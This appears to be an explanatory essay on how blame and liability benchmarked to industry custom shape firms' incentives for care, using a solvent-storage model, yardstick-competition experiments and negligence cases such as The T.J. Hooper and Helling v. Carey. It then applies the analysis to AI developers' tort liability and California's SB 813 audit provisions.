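With half blame, the outcome depends on what care costs. Each unit beyond the norm saves a firm $5,000, so at $6,000 a unit the firms again all end up at 5. If a unit cost $4,000, they would all climb to 10, whereas under the median rule they would still stop at 5. Softening the blame for a missing precaution therefore does little harm if the precaution is cheap, as an overflow alarm is, but dropping the blame altogether removes the incentive whatever the precaution costs.

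The half-blame rule also makes the first improvements the hardest to obtain. The first middle firm to move from 5 to 6 saves only half a point, and so does the second. Only two firms then lack unit 6, so most firms no longer share that shortfall. The middle firm still at 5 now has 3 points of blame instead of 2.5, although its conduct hasn't changed, and it would save a full point by moving to 6.

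### How a low norm sustains itself

Suppose critics use the median and all five firms are at 5. A firm that dropped to 4 would save $6,000 on care but lose $10,000 through blame, and a firm that rose to 6 would spend $6,000 more and gain nothing, so every firm stays at 5. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning that no firm gains by changing its level alone. The same is true if all five firms are at 3 or at 9, so critics who judge by the median help preserve whatever level the industry started from.

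The norm can also fall if several firms cut back. In the original example, one middle firm that drops to 4 gets a point of blame. If two of them drop to 4, the median falls to 4 and neither gets any blame, while the laggard's blame falls from 3 points to 2. This can happen without planning, since a firm may follow a rival that has already cut back. A competitor clause in an AI company's safety policy permits this by letting the company weaken safeguards in response to what competitors do.

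Comparing every firm with the best one would give the five firms 0, 3, 3, 3 and 6 points of blame. The four lower firms would each save a point with their next unit of care, but the best firm gains nothing by moving to 9 and loses nothing by falling to 7. If it falls, everyone else's blame falls as well. Once the firms are level, none has a reason to be the first to improve. A critic who wants the best firm to keep improving has to either give it credit for being ahead or hold it to a fixed standard.

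### Yardstick competition

The last rule in the table adapts an idea from the regulation of monopolies. A water company with no competitors has little reason to cut its costs if the regulator responds by lowering its price. In *A Theory of Yardstick Competition*, Shleifer (1985) proposed basing each firm's price on the costs of identical firms elsewhere. A company that cuts its own costs then keeps the savings, and in equilibrium each firm reduces costs by the socially efficient amount. Shleifer noted that Medicare, the American public health insurer, already paid hospitals in a similar way, at rates based on groups of diagnoses.

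*Design of Yardstick Competition and Consumer Prices* (Dijkstra, Haan and Mulder, 2015) shows why it matters that a firm's own costs are left out of its benchmark. In the paper's model, a manager cares about profit but also enjoys the easier life that comes with high costs. This second benefit is −*ac*² + *bc*, where *c* is the firm's cost per unit and *a* and *b* are constants. If the permitted price depends only on other firms, raising cost by one euro loses one euro of profit on each unit sold, and the manager chooses a cost of (*b* − 1)/2*a*, which is also the socially best level. If the price is instead the industry average cost, and the firm has a share *s* of the market, raising its cost by one euro also raises the price by *s* euros. The firm then loses only 1 − *s* euros per unit, so the manager chooses a higher cost, (*b* − 1 + *s*)/2*a*.

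If critics compared each of the five firms with an average that included the firm itself, a unit of care would reduce its blame by 0.8 points instead of 1, because the firm would also raise that average.

The credit is just as important. Without it, the last rule gives the firms 0, 0, 0, 0 and 3.75 points, and only the laggard has a reason to do more. Sidgwick's habit of admiring whatever rises above the average would supply some credit. But admiration would have to help a firm as much as blame hurts it, and newspapers seldom report on firms whose tanks don't leak.

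Even with credit, the firms' scores always add up to zero. If all five cut their care by two units, to 6, 3, 3, 3 and 0, every score stays the same and each firm saves $12,000 a year, but the wells are in greater danger. No firm would do this alone, since it would lose a point for each unit it cut. But one firm's extra unit of care lowers each of its four rivals' scores by a quarter of a point, so the industry as a whole gains nothing from being careful. The firms therefore have a common interest in persuading one another to take less care.

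Dijkstra and colleagues tested how often players give in to a similar temptation. In the main comparison, 132 students played in pairs as firms, one twice the size of the other. In each of at least 20 rounds, they could chat anonymously before choosing a cost between 1 and 20. Consumers then paid a price that depended on the benchmark. Both players did best if they agreed on a cost of 12. When the benchmark was the other firm's cost, competing players should have chosen 1.

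| Benchmark | Price predicted without collusion | Average price observed | Cases in which both firms chose 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the other firms | 1.00 | 9.80 | 56.1% |
| Unweighted industry average | 6.00 | 10.99 | 71.2% |
| Industry average weighted by size | 6.67 | 10.76 | 43.4% |
| Best firm | 12.00 | 11.65 | 92.0% |

Comparison with the other firm produced the lowest average price, though this was still far above the prediction. Comparison with the best firm did worst. The 92% under that rule is not clear evidence of collusion, because 12 was also the most profitable of several price levels that players could sustain without agreement. A player who undercut the other would have gained nothing, because this would have lowered the permitted price for both.

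Another part of the experiment, with 423 students in groups of two or three firms, compared only two benchmarks, the average of the other firms and the size-weighted industry average. Prices averaged 9.71 under the first and 10.32 under the second, a difference significant only at the 10% level, and the rate of full collusion was 52.8% under both. Collusion would probably be less common in a large industry whose firms cannot talk privately before every decision, although they could talk through a trade association. The students also faced no penalty for fixing costs, and they were playing for money, which may not motivate people as blame does.

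Fierce competition can encourage collusion. In *Collusion under Yardstick Competition*, Potters and colleagues hypothesised that firms would collude more when they expected to earn less by competing. Dijkstra and colleagues report that, with two equal firms, the Potters experiment found higher prices when each firm was compared with the average of the others than when it was compared with the industry average. The extra collusion more than cancelled the stronger incentive created by using the others' average.

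Chong and Huet (2006) suggest a partial remedy in *Yardstick competition, franchise bidding and collusive incentives*. They model two identical firms that deal repeatedly with a regulator, and find that collusion is harder to sustain if the regulator rewards a firm for telling the truth. Critics could likewise credit a firm that publishes the actual cost of an extra precaution, especially if its rivals have been calling the precaution unaffordable.

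### What other firms' results can show

The best argument for judging firms against one another is that their results contain information about luck. Bengt Holmström wrote in the abstract of *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982) that "competition per se is worthless," and the paper showed that relative evaluation is valuable only as a way to extract this information.

Suppose critics can see whether a firm's tanks spill but not how much care the firm takes. A storm comes in one year out of five and makes every tank on the river overflow. In other years, a careful firm has a 5% chance of a spill and a careless firm 25%. A critic who starts out thinking a firm is 50% likely to be careless, and learns only that it had a spill, should raise that estimate to 63%. If the critic then learns that a neighbouring firm had no spill, there was no storm, and the estimate rises to 83%. If all four neighbours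 had spills as well, a storm almost certainly caused them, and the estimate falls back to about 50%.

This works only because the storm hits everyone. *Should They Compete or Should They Cooperate?* (Fleckinger, Martimort and Roux, 2024) reviews the theory using a model with two agents, such as employees or regulated firms, whose effort nobody else can see. When luck tends to help or hurt both agents together, the cheapest way to motivate them is to reward each for doing better than the other. If their luck is independent, one agent's result gives no information about the other's effort, so they should be judged separately. If good luck for one tends to mean bad luck for the other, it is best to reward them when both succeed.

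A tournament is the simplest kind of relative judgment, since it requires only a ranking. The economists Lazear and Rosen argued in 1981 that ranking people can be cheaper than measuring what each has achieved. Suppose two agents compete in the model of Fleckinger and colleagues, and effort raises each agent's chance of a good result from 50% to 80%. An agent who slacks while the other works hard wins 35% of the time instead of 50%, however strongly shared luck affects them both. *A Comparison of Tournaments and Contracts*, by the economists Green and Stokey, shows that when agents dislike risk, the best tournament beats the best individual contracts if shared luck varies widely enough, but does worse if there is no shared luck.

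A campaign that names only the worst firm in an industry makes firms compete only to avoid last place. With the laggard at 2, each of the middle firms can fall to 3 without being named. If they don't fall, the laggard has to reach 5 to draw level with them, so small improvements won't keep it from being named.

Comparisons can also help critics who don't know how much to expect. Fleckinger and colleagues mention a tournament among teachers in Israel that improved their performance, even though officials could have judged each teacher directly by students' test scores. They suggest that one reason for the tournament may be that nobody knew what score was reasonable. Critics of the solvent firms may also be unsure whether any firm can reach 10.

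This gives little support to the median as a limit on what critics may demand. Firms can't control a storm, but the three firms at level 5 chose that level of care. If critics can see how much care a firm takes, they don't need its rivals' results to guess at its effort. The firm at 8 is good evidence that a similar firm could reach 8. The three firms at 5 show that 5 is possible, but they would show that 6 is impossible only if they had tried to reach it and failed, and the median rule gives them no reason to try.

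### Pooled blame and capped blame

Critics sometimes blame an industry as a whole, for example when several firms' solvent has mixed in the groundwater and nobody can tell whose it is. If the firms on the river then share the blame equally, the best firm has 5 points instead of 2 and the laggard 5 instead of 8. This is unfair, and it also gives each firm almost no reason to improve. A unit of care costs a firm $6,000 and saves it only $2,000, or $200 if there are fifty firms in the pool. Economists call this free riding, because each firm can benefit from the others' care without paying for any itself.

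Pooled blame gives the other firms a reason to want the laggard to improve. If the laggard rose from 2 to 5, it would spend $18,000 a year and save only $6,000, but the other four would save $24,000 between them. They could pay the laggard the missing $12,000 and still be $12,000 better off. Fleckinger and colleagues find more generally that judging agents collectively works better when they can monitor one another and cooperate. An industry that runs its own inspections and can expel members might manage that. Under yardstick competition, the same cooperation would be a problem, because it would let all the firms lower their standards together.

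*How to share it out* (2017) shows that a team can overcome free riding by sharing out its rewards according to a ranking of its members' efforts, even when the ranking is noisy. Similarly, someone who cannot measure the care taken at each site may still be able to tell which firm looks worst, and could assign it the largest share of the blame.

Capping blame at 4 points causes a different problem. The laggard is 8 units short, so it would have to add five units of care, at a cost of $30,000 a year, before its blame fell by a single point. Reaching 10 units would cost $48,000 and save only $40,000 through reduced blame. Meanwhile, it can abandon the little care it takes and save $12,000 without receiving any more blame. If blame were the only reason for care, even the best firm would do better to abandon all of it, since it would save $48,000 and receive two more points of blame.

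Few critics announce a cap on blame, but attention is limited, and a firm that everyone already calls a disgrace may have no reputation left to lose. Economists study a similar limit on punishment, called limited liability, which applies when an agent cannot lose more than it has. According to Fleckinger and colleagues, whoever wants effort from such an agent has to leave it a reward greater than what would compensate it for the effort. Critics could offer a laggard at the cap credit for partial improvement, since otherwise the firm gains nothing by moving from 2 to 5, even though the move makes the wells safer.

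Equal shares and the cap are therefore the rules in the table that fail to give the laggard a reason to improve, and neither is a discount for common practice. A critic who says that all solvent firms are equally bad protects the laggard more than a critic who excuses the missing alarms but condemns the missing wall.

### Unequal costs, rare accidents, large firms and indifferent ones

The model assumes that care costs every firm the same. Suppose instead that the laggard has old tanks and each unit of care costs it $12,000. It would not improve under any rule in the table, because none saves it more than $10,000 a unit. Shleifer extended his scheme to firms that differ in ways the regulator can observe, and Ofwat, the British water regulator, uses statistical models to compare such firms. Critics could similarly expect less of a firm with old tanks. That might make the blame fairer, but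 the next unit of care would still cost the firm $12,000. And if firms can choose which differences count, every laggard will claim one that lowers what critics expect of it.

Critics may also learn about a firm's care only after an accident. Suppose a firm's chance of a spill in any year is 24% minus two percentage points for each unit of care, or 20% for the laggard, 14% for a middle firm and 8% for the best firm. If critics apply the fixed standard only to firms that have had a spill, the laggard's expected blame is 20% of 8 points, or 1.6. One more unit of care would reduce that to 18% of 7 points, or 1.26. The laggard would save 0.34 points, worth $3,400, but a unit of care costs $6,000, so it adds none.

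A middle firm would save 0.22 points and the best firm only 0.10, so waiting for accidents weakens the incentive most for the best firm. Waiting does give a firm at the cap some reason to improve, because care makes a spill less likely, but the laggard would save just 0.08 points. Critics could make up for the rarity of accidents by blaming firms more severely when one happens, but only up to the cap. The laggard also has about a one in three chance of going five years without a spill, and its managers may take this as proof that they were right.

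Firms also differ in size. If critics measure common practice by volume, a laggard that stores 60% of the river's solvent sets the median, and no firm falls below it. If critics use an industry average weighted by size, a firm with two-thirds of the market that adds a unit of care raises its own benchmark by two-thirds of a unit, so it reduces its blame by only a third of a point. Leaving the firm out of its own benchmark solves that problem but can give its rivals credit for unsafe conduct. With the laggard at 60% of the market and the other four firms at 10% each, a middle firm at 5 would face a benchmark of 3.33 and receive 1.67 points of credit, even though it is still 5 units short of safe.

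Reputation can create free riding even when critics judge firms one by one. Fleckinger and colleagues describe managers who work hard to convince future employers that they are talented. If the managers' talents have something in common, and employers look at everyone's results, each manager is tempted to rely on the others' efforts. Judging each manager only on their own results avoids this. Similarly, if the public takes one clean solvent firm as a sign that solvent firms are generally clean, the careful firm's rivals share the benefit.

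The assumption most likely to fail for the laggard is that blame costs it as much as it costs the other firms. A firm that sells to a few buyers who never ask about its tanks may be close to the indifferent end of Tsai's scale. If a point of blame costs the laggard $2,000 instead of $10,000, it will not buy a $6,000 unit of care under any of the six rules. This could well be why it is at 2. Harsher blame for the whole industry would then mainly change what the other four firms do. To get the laggard to buy more care, someone would have to fine it at least $4,000 for each missing unit or persuade its buyers to ask about the tanks.

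## Court rulings and statutes on industry custom as a defence

When someone sues a firm for carelessness, a court has to decide how much care the firm should have taken. Lawyers call this the standard of care, and a firm that falls below it is negligent. A firm that followed its industry's custom will usually ask the court to adopt that custom as the standard. If the court agrees, the firm pays nothing for a shortfall that most of its rivals share, as under the median rule on the river.

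American courts generally treat industry custom as evidence of what a careful firm would do, but they can still find that the custom itself was careless. Medicine is the main exception.

### The tugs without radios

The best-known American case on custom began in March 1928, when the tugs *T.J. Hooper* and *Montrose* left Virginia, each towing three barges of coal. They passed the Delaware breakwater, where they could have sheltered, around midnight on 8 March in fair weather. The next day a gale caught them near Atlantic City, and the last barge in each tow later sank. The owners of the coal sued the barge company, which sued the tugs.

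Four other tugs with three loaded barges had set out on the same afternoon, and all four had taken shelter behind the breakwater on 8 March. A naval station at Arlington broadcast weather forecasts twice a day, and that morning's predicted increasing winds from the east and southeast. Three of the four captains testified, and all had received radio reports. Two of them admitted that seeing other tugs turn in had also influenced them.

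The captains of the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* owned radios too, but neither set worked, and the one on the *Montrose* was home-made. The captain of the *Montrose* said he would certainly have taken shelter if he had received the reports. The captain of the *Hooper* said he would "quite likely" have done so, though he later qualified this.

In *The T.J. Hooper*, the trial judge, Coxe (1931), held that the tugs' owner had a duty to supply radio receivers, although no statute required tugs of this kind to carry them. He based the duty largely on custom. One of the captains had testified that 90% of coastwise tugs carried radios. Coxe concluded that their use was almost universal, so the owner had fallen below the industry's own practice.

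On appeal in *The T.J. Hooper*, Hand (1932) reached the same result but rejected the finding about custom. He wrote that only one company supplied its tugs with radios and the rest relied on their crews. Hand thought the owner could not defend itself on the ground that the industry had not generally adopted receivers, since "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new equipment that it could already buy. In his view, an industry may never set its own tests, and courts must in the end decide what care requires. Some precautions are so plainly necessary that a firm has no excuse for omitting them, even if every other firm omits them too.

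Hand explained why a radio was such a precaution. A suitable set was cheap and reasonably reliable. A tug pulling heavy barges strung out over half a mile can hardly manoeuvre, so its captain needs early warning of bad weather, and radio forecasts gave warnings he could not get any other way. Hand derived this fixed requirement from the cost of the radio and the danger of going without it.

But some tugs did have radios, and Hand wrote that when some firms have thought a device necessary, a court can at least say that they were right and the others "too slack". On that reasoning, the owner loses because more careful firms existed. Hand's broader statement, about an industry in which nobody takes the precaution, went beyond what he needed to decide the case.

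The tugs' owner also blamed the barges. One had left port overloaded, and the other leaked more than a foot of water a day. Both courts found the barges unfit for the voyage and made the barge company share the liability to the coal owners and bear half of its own loss. The barges' condition did not excuse the tugs' missing radios.

### Whether radios were already customary

Several scholars think Hand misread the evidence. William Landes and Richard Posner examined the record of the case, and Richard Epstein revisited its history a few years later in *The Path to the T. J. Hooper* (1992). According to Hemel's *Tort Law as a Public Good* (2016), all three concluded that at least 90% of tugs on the East Coast had radios. Epstein accused Hand of distorting the facts and the precedents to write a "populist manifesto".

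Much of the disagreement comes from which radios each judge counted. Coxe included those that belonged to the captains, which he acknowledged were many, while Hand counted only those that owners supplied. Coxe's count is a better measure of how many tugs could hear a forecast, but Hand's is a better measure of what the companies did about safety, since an owner who leaves the matter to its captains hasn't adopted a precaution. The 90% figure is also less reliable than it looks, because Coxe's opinion takes it from a single witness, the captain of the *Menominee*, and is inconsistent about whether he or his employer owned the radio on his tug.

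If the critics are right, the *Hooper*'s owner lagged behind its industry, so the most famous ruling against the custom defence concerned a firm that could not honestly have used it. Hand's principle may still be sound, but the case would not be an example of an industry that had fallen behind. Hemel also reports Landes and Posner's observation that later courts generally cite Hand without rejecting custom as firmly as he did.

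### Customers and strangers

Landes and Posner objected to Hand's reasoning as well as his facts. The barge company was a customer that had hired the tugs. If radios cost much less than the losses they prevented, a tug company could have installed them and charged a little more, and barge companies would gladly have paid. Landes and Posner could not see why such a precaution would fail to become customary.

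Posner was also a federal judge, and in a later case about a runaway barge he worked out when this argument applies. In April 1988 a tugboat crew working for National Marine, a barge company, tied up a barge full of lumber at a dock on a Chicago canal. TDI, which ran the dock, was slow to unload it. Nearly five days later the ropes broke, and the barge drifted into another dock and two boats, causing a little over $100,000 in damage. The trial judge held both firms negligent and assigned two-thirds of the fault to National Marine. Each appealed, claiming the other was solely responsible.

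Posner (1993), in *Rodi Yachts Incorporated v. National Marine Incorporated*, first considered the people whose property the barge had hit. They had no current or prospective dealings with either firm, so they could not demand better ropes or take their business elsewhere. Only liability can make firms take account of harm to strangers. A custom that develops without liability may not reflect the full cost of accidents, and so may require too little care. In cases like this, Posner thought Hand's principle "obviously sound".

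Customers are different because a firm that endangers them may lose their business or have to lower its price. The resulting custom reflects what customers will pay for safety as well as what firms want to spend. Posner suggested that the law's main role is then to protect customers who reasonably expect a firm to follow its industry's custom.

The two firms in the case were in this second position towards each other. They had no written agreement, but the trade had a well-understood division of labour. The barge owner tied up the barge with enough sound rope, and the dock operator inspected the ropes while the barge was there. TDI received only about one barge a year and had no employee who could inspect one. Posner did not accept that as an excuse, since a firm can't escape liability by failing to equip itself to be careful. TDI could have warned National Marine that nobody would be checking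 the ropes.

He sent the case back for better findings of fact and told the trial judge to concentrate on which firm had departed from the custom. The trial judge did not need to work out the costs and benefits of barge safety from the beginning. The custom was probably good because the firms competed for business and both faced liability to strangers if a barge broke loose, so they gained by giving each task to whichever firm could do it more cheaply.

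A custom is better evidence of adequate care if it developed among firms that already had to pay for the harm they caused. The solvent firms' custom of doing without alarms did not develop under such liability, unless households had successfully sued over contaminated wells.

Hemel doubts that even customers can produce a reliable custom, because somebody first has to find out whether a precaution works. In his example, a tug, barge and cargo are worth 1,000, and without a radio the chance of losing them is 10 in 1,000. A radio costs 7 and will reduce that chance to either 1 in 1,000 or 9 in 1,000, which the owner thinks are equally likely. The expected benefit is therefore 5, less than the radio's price, so the owner does not buy one.

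The owner could pay 2 for a study to find out which figure is right. There is a 50% chance the study would show that a radio saves 9, in which case buying one would leave the owner 2 better off. Otherwise it would change nothing. The study is therefore worth 1 to an owner with one tug, which is less than it costs, so no such owner commissions it. It would be worth 100 to an industry of a hundred such tugs, but its results are easy to copy, so each owner would rather somebody else paid.

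An industry of sensible firms with sensible customers may therefore go without a worthwhile precaution for years. Hemel thinks lawsuits help correct this. After an accident, both sides have a reason to pay for evidence about the precaution, and the court's written decision makes the findings available to everyone. The findings can also show that an accepted precaution is a waste of money. This is a good reply to Landes and Posner, though it relies on cases reaching judgment, since other firms may learn very little if the parties settle privately.

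Customers also have to know about a danger before they can bargain over it. A barge company can ask whether a tug has a radio, but a patient may not know that a medical test exists.

### Why medical custom usually settles the matter

In most negligence cases, the jury asks what a reasonable person would have done. In medical cases, it traditionally asks whether the doctor acted with the skill and care of a member of the profession in good standing. The standard for choosing comparable doctors has changed over time, but a doctor who followed the profession's custom wins under this rule.

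One reason courts defer more to custom in medicine is that judges and jurors know little about the subject. They can understand why a tug needs a weather forecast much more easily than they can choose between two treatments. Doctors' customs may also deserve more trust than those of firms that handle solvents. A doctor who charges for each test has no financial motive to leave one out, whereas such a firm saves money on every alarm it does not fit.

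The Supreme Court of Washington State departed from the traditional rule in 1974, in a case brought by Barbara Helling. She had first consulted two ophthalmologists about her short sight in 1959, and from 1963 she returned repeatedly, mainly because her contact lenses irritated her eyes. They first measured the pressure inside her eyes in October 1968, when she was 32. She had glaucoma, which damages the optic nerve, and had already lost almost all of her peripheral vision. One of the doctors thought she had probably had the disease for at least ten years.

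In *Helling v. Carey*, experts for both sides agreed that ophthalmologists did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma. About one person in 25,000 in that age group had the disease, compared with 2% or 3% of older people. The jury found for the doctors, but the court held that they had been negligent and left only the amount of damages for a new trial. Hunter (1974) wrote for the court that the test was simple, harmless and relatively inexpensive, and that the disease could be halted if doctors found it early. Hunter quoted Hand's opinion and Justice Holmes, who wrote in 1903 that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done" but does not determine it.

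*Helling* is a questionable case for overruling custom. If a test cost $10, for instance, finding one young patient with glaucoma would cost about $250,000, before any follow-up for people who turned out to be healthy. Saving someone's sight may well be worth that, but the court did not do the calculation. Hunter argued that the one patient in 25,000 was entitled to the same protection as people over 40, which would justify almost any test for any rare disease. The profession also had a reason for its custom and could support it with figures, while the solvent firms have offered nothing comparable for leaving out the alarm.

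On the other hand, Helling could hardly have bargained for the test. Glaucoma has few early symptoms, and she had gone to specialists because she could not judge the health of her eyes herself. Posner's argument for trusting custom between firms and customers is weak when customers know so little.

Justice Robert Utter agreed that Helling should win but disliked the reasoning. By calling the doctors negligent, he wrote, the judges seemed to attach "a stigma of moral blame" to people who had taken all the precautions their profession commonly prescribed. He thought the court was in effect applying something close to strict liability, which requires no fault, and that it was fairer for the doctors to bear the loss than for their patient because they could have prevented the blindness with a simple test. On Utter's view, a court can make defendants pay even though they followed custom, without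 deciding that they deserve blame.

The state legislature responded within a year. According to a committee report, the *Helling* ruling had prompted the bill, which was meant to restore the old rule. The original version would have judged doctors by the skill and care "practiced" by others in the profession, but the legislature changed the word to "possessed" before passing the bill.

The word "possessed" in the new statute was decisive in another glaucoma case, *Gates v. Jensen*, in 1979. Elisabeth Gates was 54 and severely short-sighted, and had a borderline pressure reading. Her doctor looked at her optic nerves without dilating her pupils and told her that nothing looked wrong. She went back to the clinic twelve times over the next two years before anyone diagnosed the disease, by which time she was close to blind. Horowitz (1979) held that the jury should have considered whether reasonable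 prudence required more than the profession's usual examination. The statute did not prevent this, because ophthalmologists possessed the skill to dilate a pupil whether or not they usually did so.

Justice Dolliver dissented on this point. He thought the legislature had plainly intended to make the profession's standard decisive, and that changing one word had not altered that purpose. The committee report supports his reading, although the legislature presumably had a reason for changing the word.

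The court later interpreted another Washington statute similarly, in an opinion by Utter. According to LexPlug's summary of *Harris v. Groth*, the court found that the phrase "reasonably prudent" showed that the legislature had adopted the principle of *Helling*. The legislature's attempt to protect customary practice had therefore largely failed.

The difference between "practiced" and "possessed" matters outside medicine too. The ten solvent firms that leave out the alarm all pass if they are judged by what they practise, but fail if they are judged by the skill they possess, because each employs engineers who could fit an alarm in an afternoon.

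### Sharing liability for a common product

Courts also must decide what to do when a whole industry has sold the same harmful product and nobody can tell whose product hurt whom. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980), the Supreme Court of California dealt with DES, a drug doctors had prescribed to prevent miscarriages. Some daughters of women who took it developed cancer many years later. About 200 companies had made DES, often from an identical formula, and by then few families could find out which company had supplied their pills.

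Judith Sindell would have lost under the ordinary rule, which requires a plaintiff to show which defendant injured her. The court instead allowed her to sue companies that together had made a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each would pay a percentage of her damages equal to its market share, unless it proved that it had not made the pills her mother took. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

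Under the ruling, Sindell did not have to prove which company caused her injury, but she still had to prove that the companies had done something wrong in making or selling the drug.

Suppose three companies sold all of a drug, with market shares of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the drug injured 1,000 people, who each lost $1 million. The company with 30% of sales probably injured about 300 of them. It pays each of the 1,000 people $300,000, or $300 million in total, which is what it would have paid if those 300 had been able to identify it. The three companies together pay the full $1 billion. If a court had instead halved every company's liability because they all sold the same drug, the companies would have paid $500 million and the victims would have borne the rest.

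Victims can still bear some of the loss. If the company with 20% of the market has gone bankrupt and the others pay only their own shares, each person receives $800,000. The Supreme Court of California accepted this consequence in a later DES case, when it held that no company has to cover another's share.

Market shares are a fair measure only if every firm's product is equally dangerous. Suppose the five solvent firms from the worked model store equal amounts, and each spill does $1 million of damage to groundwater they all share. Over a century, their spill rates produce these results.

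| Firm | Expected spills | Damage caused | Payment by market share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best firm | 8 | $8 million | $14 million |
| Each of the three middle firms | 14 | $14 million | $14 million |
| Laggard | 20 | $20 million | $14 million |

The victims receive all $70 million, but the best firm pays $6 million too much and the worst firm $6 million too little. Pooled blame also encourages free riding, because another unit of care at any firm would prevent two spills over the century, worth $2 million, but save that firm only $400,000. Free riding mattered less for DES, because no company could make the same formula safer than its rivals did, although each could have tested it, warned about it or declined to sell it.

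The court in *Sindell* also considered holding the companies liable for one another's products because they had all followed the same industry standard. It declined, partly because the government strongly influenced how drug companies tested and marketed their products. The court noted that following such standards would not free a company from liability for its own drug, but thought it unfair to make a company pay for a drug it had not supplied merely because it had followed the standards.

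When a court does know what each firm did, it can divide liability by how easily each could have prevented the accident. Posner imagined that National Marine could have prevented it for $1,000 by replacing its ropes more often, and TDI for $2,000 by hiring a crane sooner. National Marine would then bear two-thirds of the liability and TDI one-third, because the firm with the cheaper precaution had less reason to neglect it. This method puts more of the liability on firms that leave out something as cheap as an overflow alarm. Harlington Wood, one of the other judges, accepted the outcome but preferred a more traditional way of comparing fault.

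### Negligence law for AI developers

Both customers and strangers may want to sue an AI developer. The customer might be a business that pays for a chatbot and receives dangerously wrong advice, and the stranger a hospital that loses its records to a criminal who used an AI system to write the attack. By Posner's reasoning, the developer gains little protection against the stranger's claim from having used the same safeguards as its competitors. Even customers may be in a position closer to Helling's than to the barge company's, since they can't easily check how thoroughly a developer tested its model.

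Legal scholars disagree about whether custom should ever settle such cases, as it usually does for doctors. In *AI Malpractice* (2024), Bryan Choi argues that a standard based on professional custom suits occupations that provide an essential service and whose experts reasonably disagree about how to do the work. He does not think society depends on AI in that way yet, and favours strict liability for now. As AI becomes part of ordinary life, he would have courts apply ordinary negligence where experts can agree on basic precautions, and professional custom where the work still requires individual judgment.

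Deferring to AI developers is problematic because they resemble the solvent firms more than the ophthalmologists. They save money and time by testing less, and much of the potential harm would fall on strangers. Their experts disagree, as doctors do, but disagreement in a young industry may only mean that nobody has yet paid for the research that would resolve it, as with Hemel's tug owners.

*U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (2024), by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, warns that developers who don't use industry-leading safety practices, such as rigorous testing before release, may increase their exposure to liability. This benchmark is higher than the industry's typical conduct and resembles Hand's remark that the tugs with radios were right. If one developer withholds a model until it has tested whether the model can help with cyberattacks,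 a third party injured by a rival's model can use this as evidence that the rival could have done the same.

Evidence of industry custom is also becoming easier to find. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires the largest developers to publish frameworks that describe, among other things, how they incorporate national and international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. A court could use these frameworks to judge whether a safeguard was common, instead of relying on one witness's estimate. Publication will also make it harder for a developer to hide that it discloses less than its rivals or ignores its own framework.

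But each safeguard that a leading developer announces gives plaintiffs evidence to use against the rest of the industry, so companies have a collective interest in announcing few of them. A fixed requirement avoids this problem, as it does in the worked model.

The approach in *Sindell* would fit AI poorly. DES pills from different makers were interchangeable, but AI models differ in what they can do and what they refuse to do. If the hospital's attacker could have used any of five models, dividing the loss by market share would make a developer with strong safeguards pay as much as one with the same market share and no safeguards. Developers also often keep usage records that may show which model the attacker used, though not if the attacker ran a copy on a private computer.

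### California's SB 813 and legal protection for meeting a standard

Legislators can reduce this uncertainty with a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it meets an approved standard. California considered one for AI developers. According to the legislative history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), an early draft would have let the state's Attorney General authorise private organisations to certify AI models. If a certified model then injured someone or damaged property, a court would have presumed that its developer had taken reasonable care unless the plaintiff proved otherwise. Later amendments removed this presumption.

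The law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026 contains no such defence. Its text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to set up a system for designating "independent verification organizations". These are auditors that have shown expertise in assessing the risks of AI systems, and developers are not required to hire them.

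If someone sues a developer over harm from an AI system, an audit conducted under a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the case. The developer can therefore tell the jury about its audit, but the jury can still find it negligent. The law creates no presumption of reasonable care that the plaintiff would have to overcome. It also does not make a developer liable solely for failing to comply with a standard, though it does not forbid a plaintiff from mentioning the failure alongside other evidence.

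An audit under SB 813 will have roughly the weight that custom has in most negligence cases. How much it helps a developer will depend on what the auditor examined and found.

The first argument for stronger protection is that an approved standard lets developers know in advance what they have to do. Without one, a developer deciding how to test a model today can only guess how a jury will judge that decision several years later. It may respond by spending heavily on precautions that look good in court, or by withholding a useful product.

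Protection might also attract laggards, depending on the level of the standard. The solvent firms have care levels of 8, 5, 5, 5 and 2, and each unit of care costs $6,000 a year. Suppose that protection from lawsuits is worth $25,000 a year to each firm, and that a firm keeps its present level unless the standard gives it a reason to move. If the state sets the standard at 5, the laggard joins because it can qualify by spending $18,000 more a year. The three middle firms already qualify. The best firm is just as well protected at 5 as at 8, so it can cut its annual spending by $18,000, which leaves the industry's average level of care at 5.

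If the state sets the standard at 8, the best firm has to stay where it is. Each middle firm spends $18,000 to rise to 8. The laggard would have to spend $36,000 for protection worth $25,000, so it remains at 2. Average care rises to 6.8, but the households beside the laggard are no safer. It is hard to set a single standard that the laggard will choose to meet and that is still high enough for the other firms.

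An intermediate draft of SB 813 offered one way around this. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, it would have created minimum standards, based on existing California law, and advanced standards for systems that substantially exceeded the minimum. A legislature could offer modest protection for meeting the minimum standards and fuller protection for meeting the advanced ones, which would give both laggards and leaders a reason to improve. The enacted law does not have these two levels.

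Some laggards would ignore any safe harbour. Protection from lawsuits is worth little to a firm that nobody is likely to sue or that could not pay a large judgment, such as a small developer that releases a dangerous model and then closes down. A safe harbour mainly attracts firms with more to lose from a lawsuit, which are more likely to be careful already.

The main argument against a safe harbour is that its standard may be too low and stay that way. Companies know more than officials about what companies can do, and they prefer rules they already satisfy. SB 813 requires the agency to consult working groups that include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. These groups give the agency information it needs, but they also let the companies agree on how much care is enough. Developers may also pay their own auditors, although the law forbids making the payment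 depend on the result.

AI also changes quickly, so a standard that was demanding when officials wrote it may miss the most serious danger two years later. The law tells the agency to review its criteria regularly and take account of new technology and emerging best practices. If meeting the standard were a complete defence, companies would have strong reason to resist those revisions, and injured people would have little reason to sue. The public would then lose the evidence about better precautions that Hemel expects lawsuits to produce.

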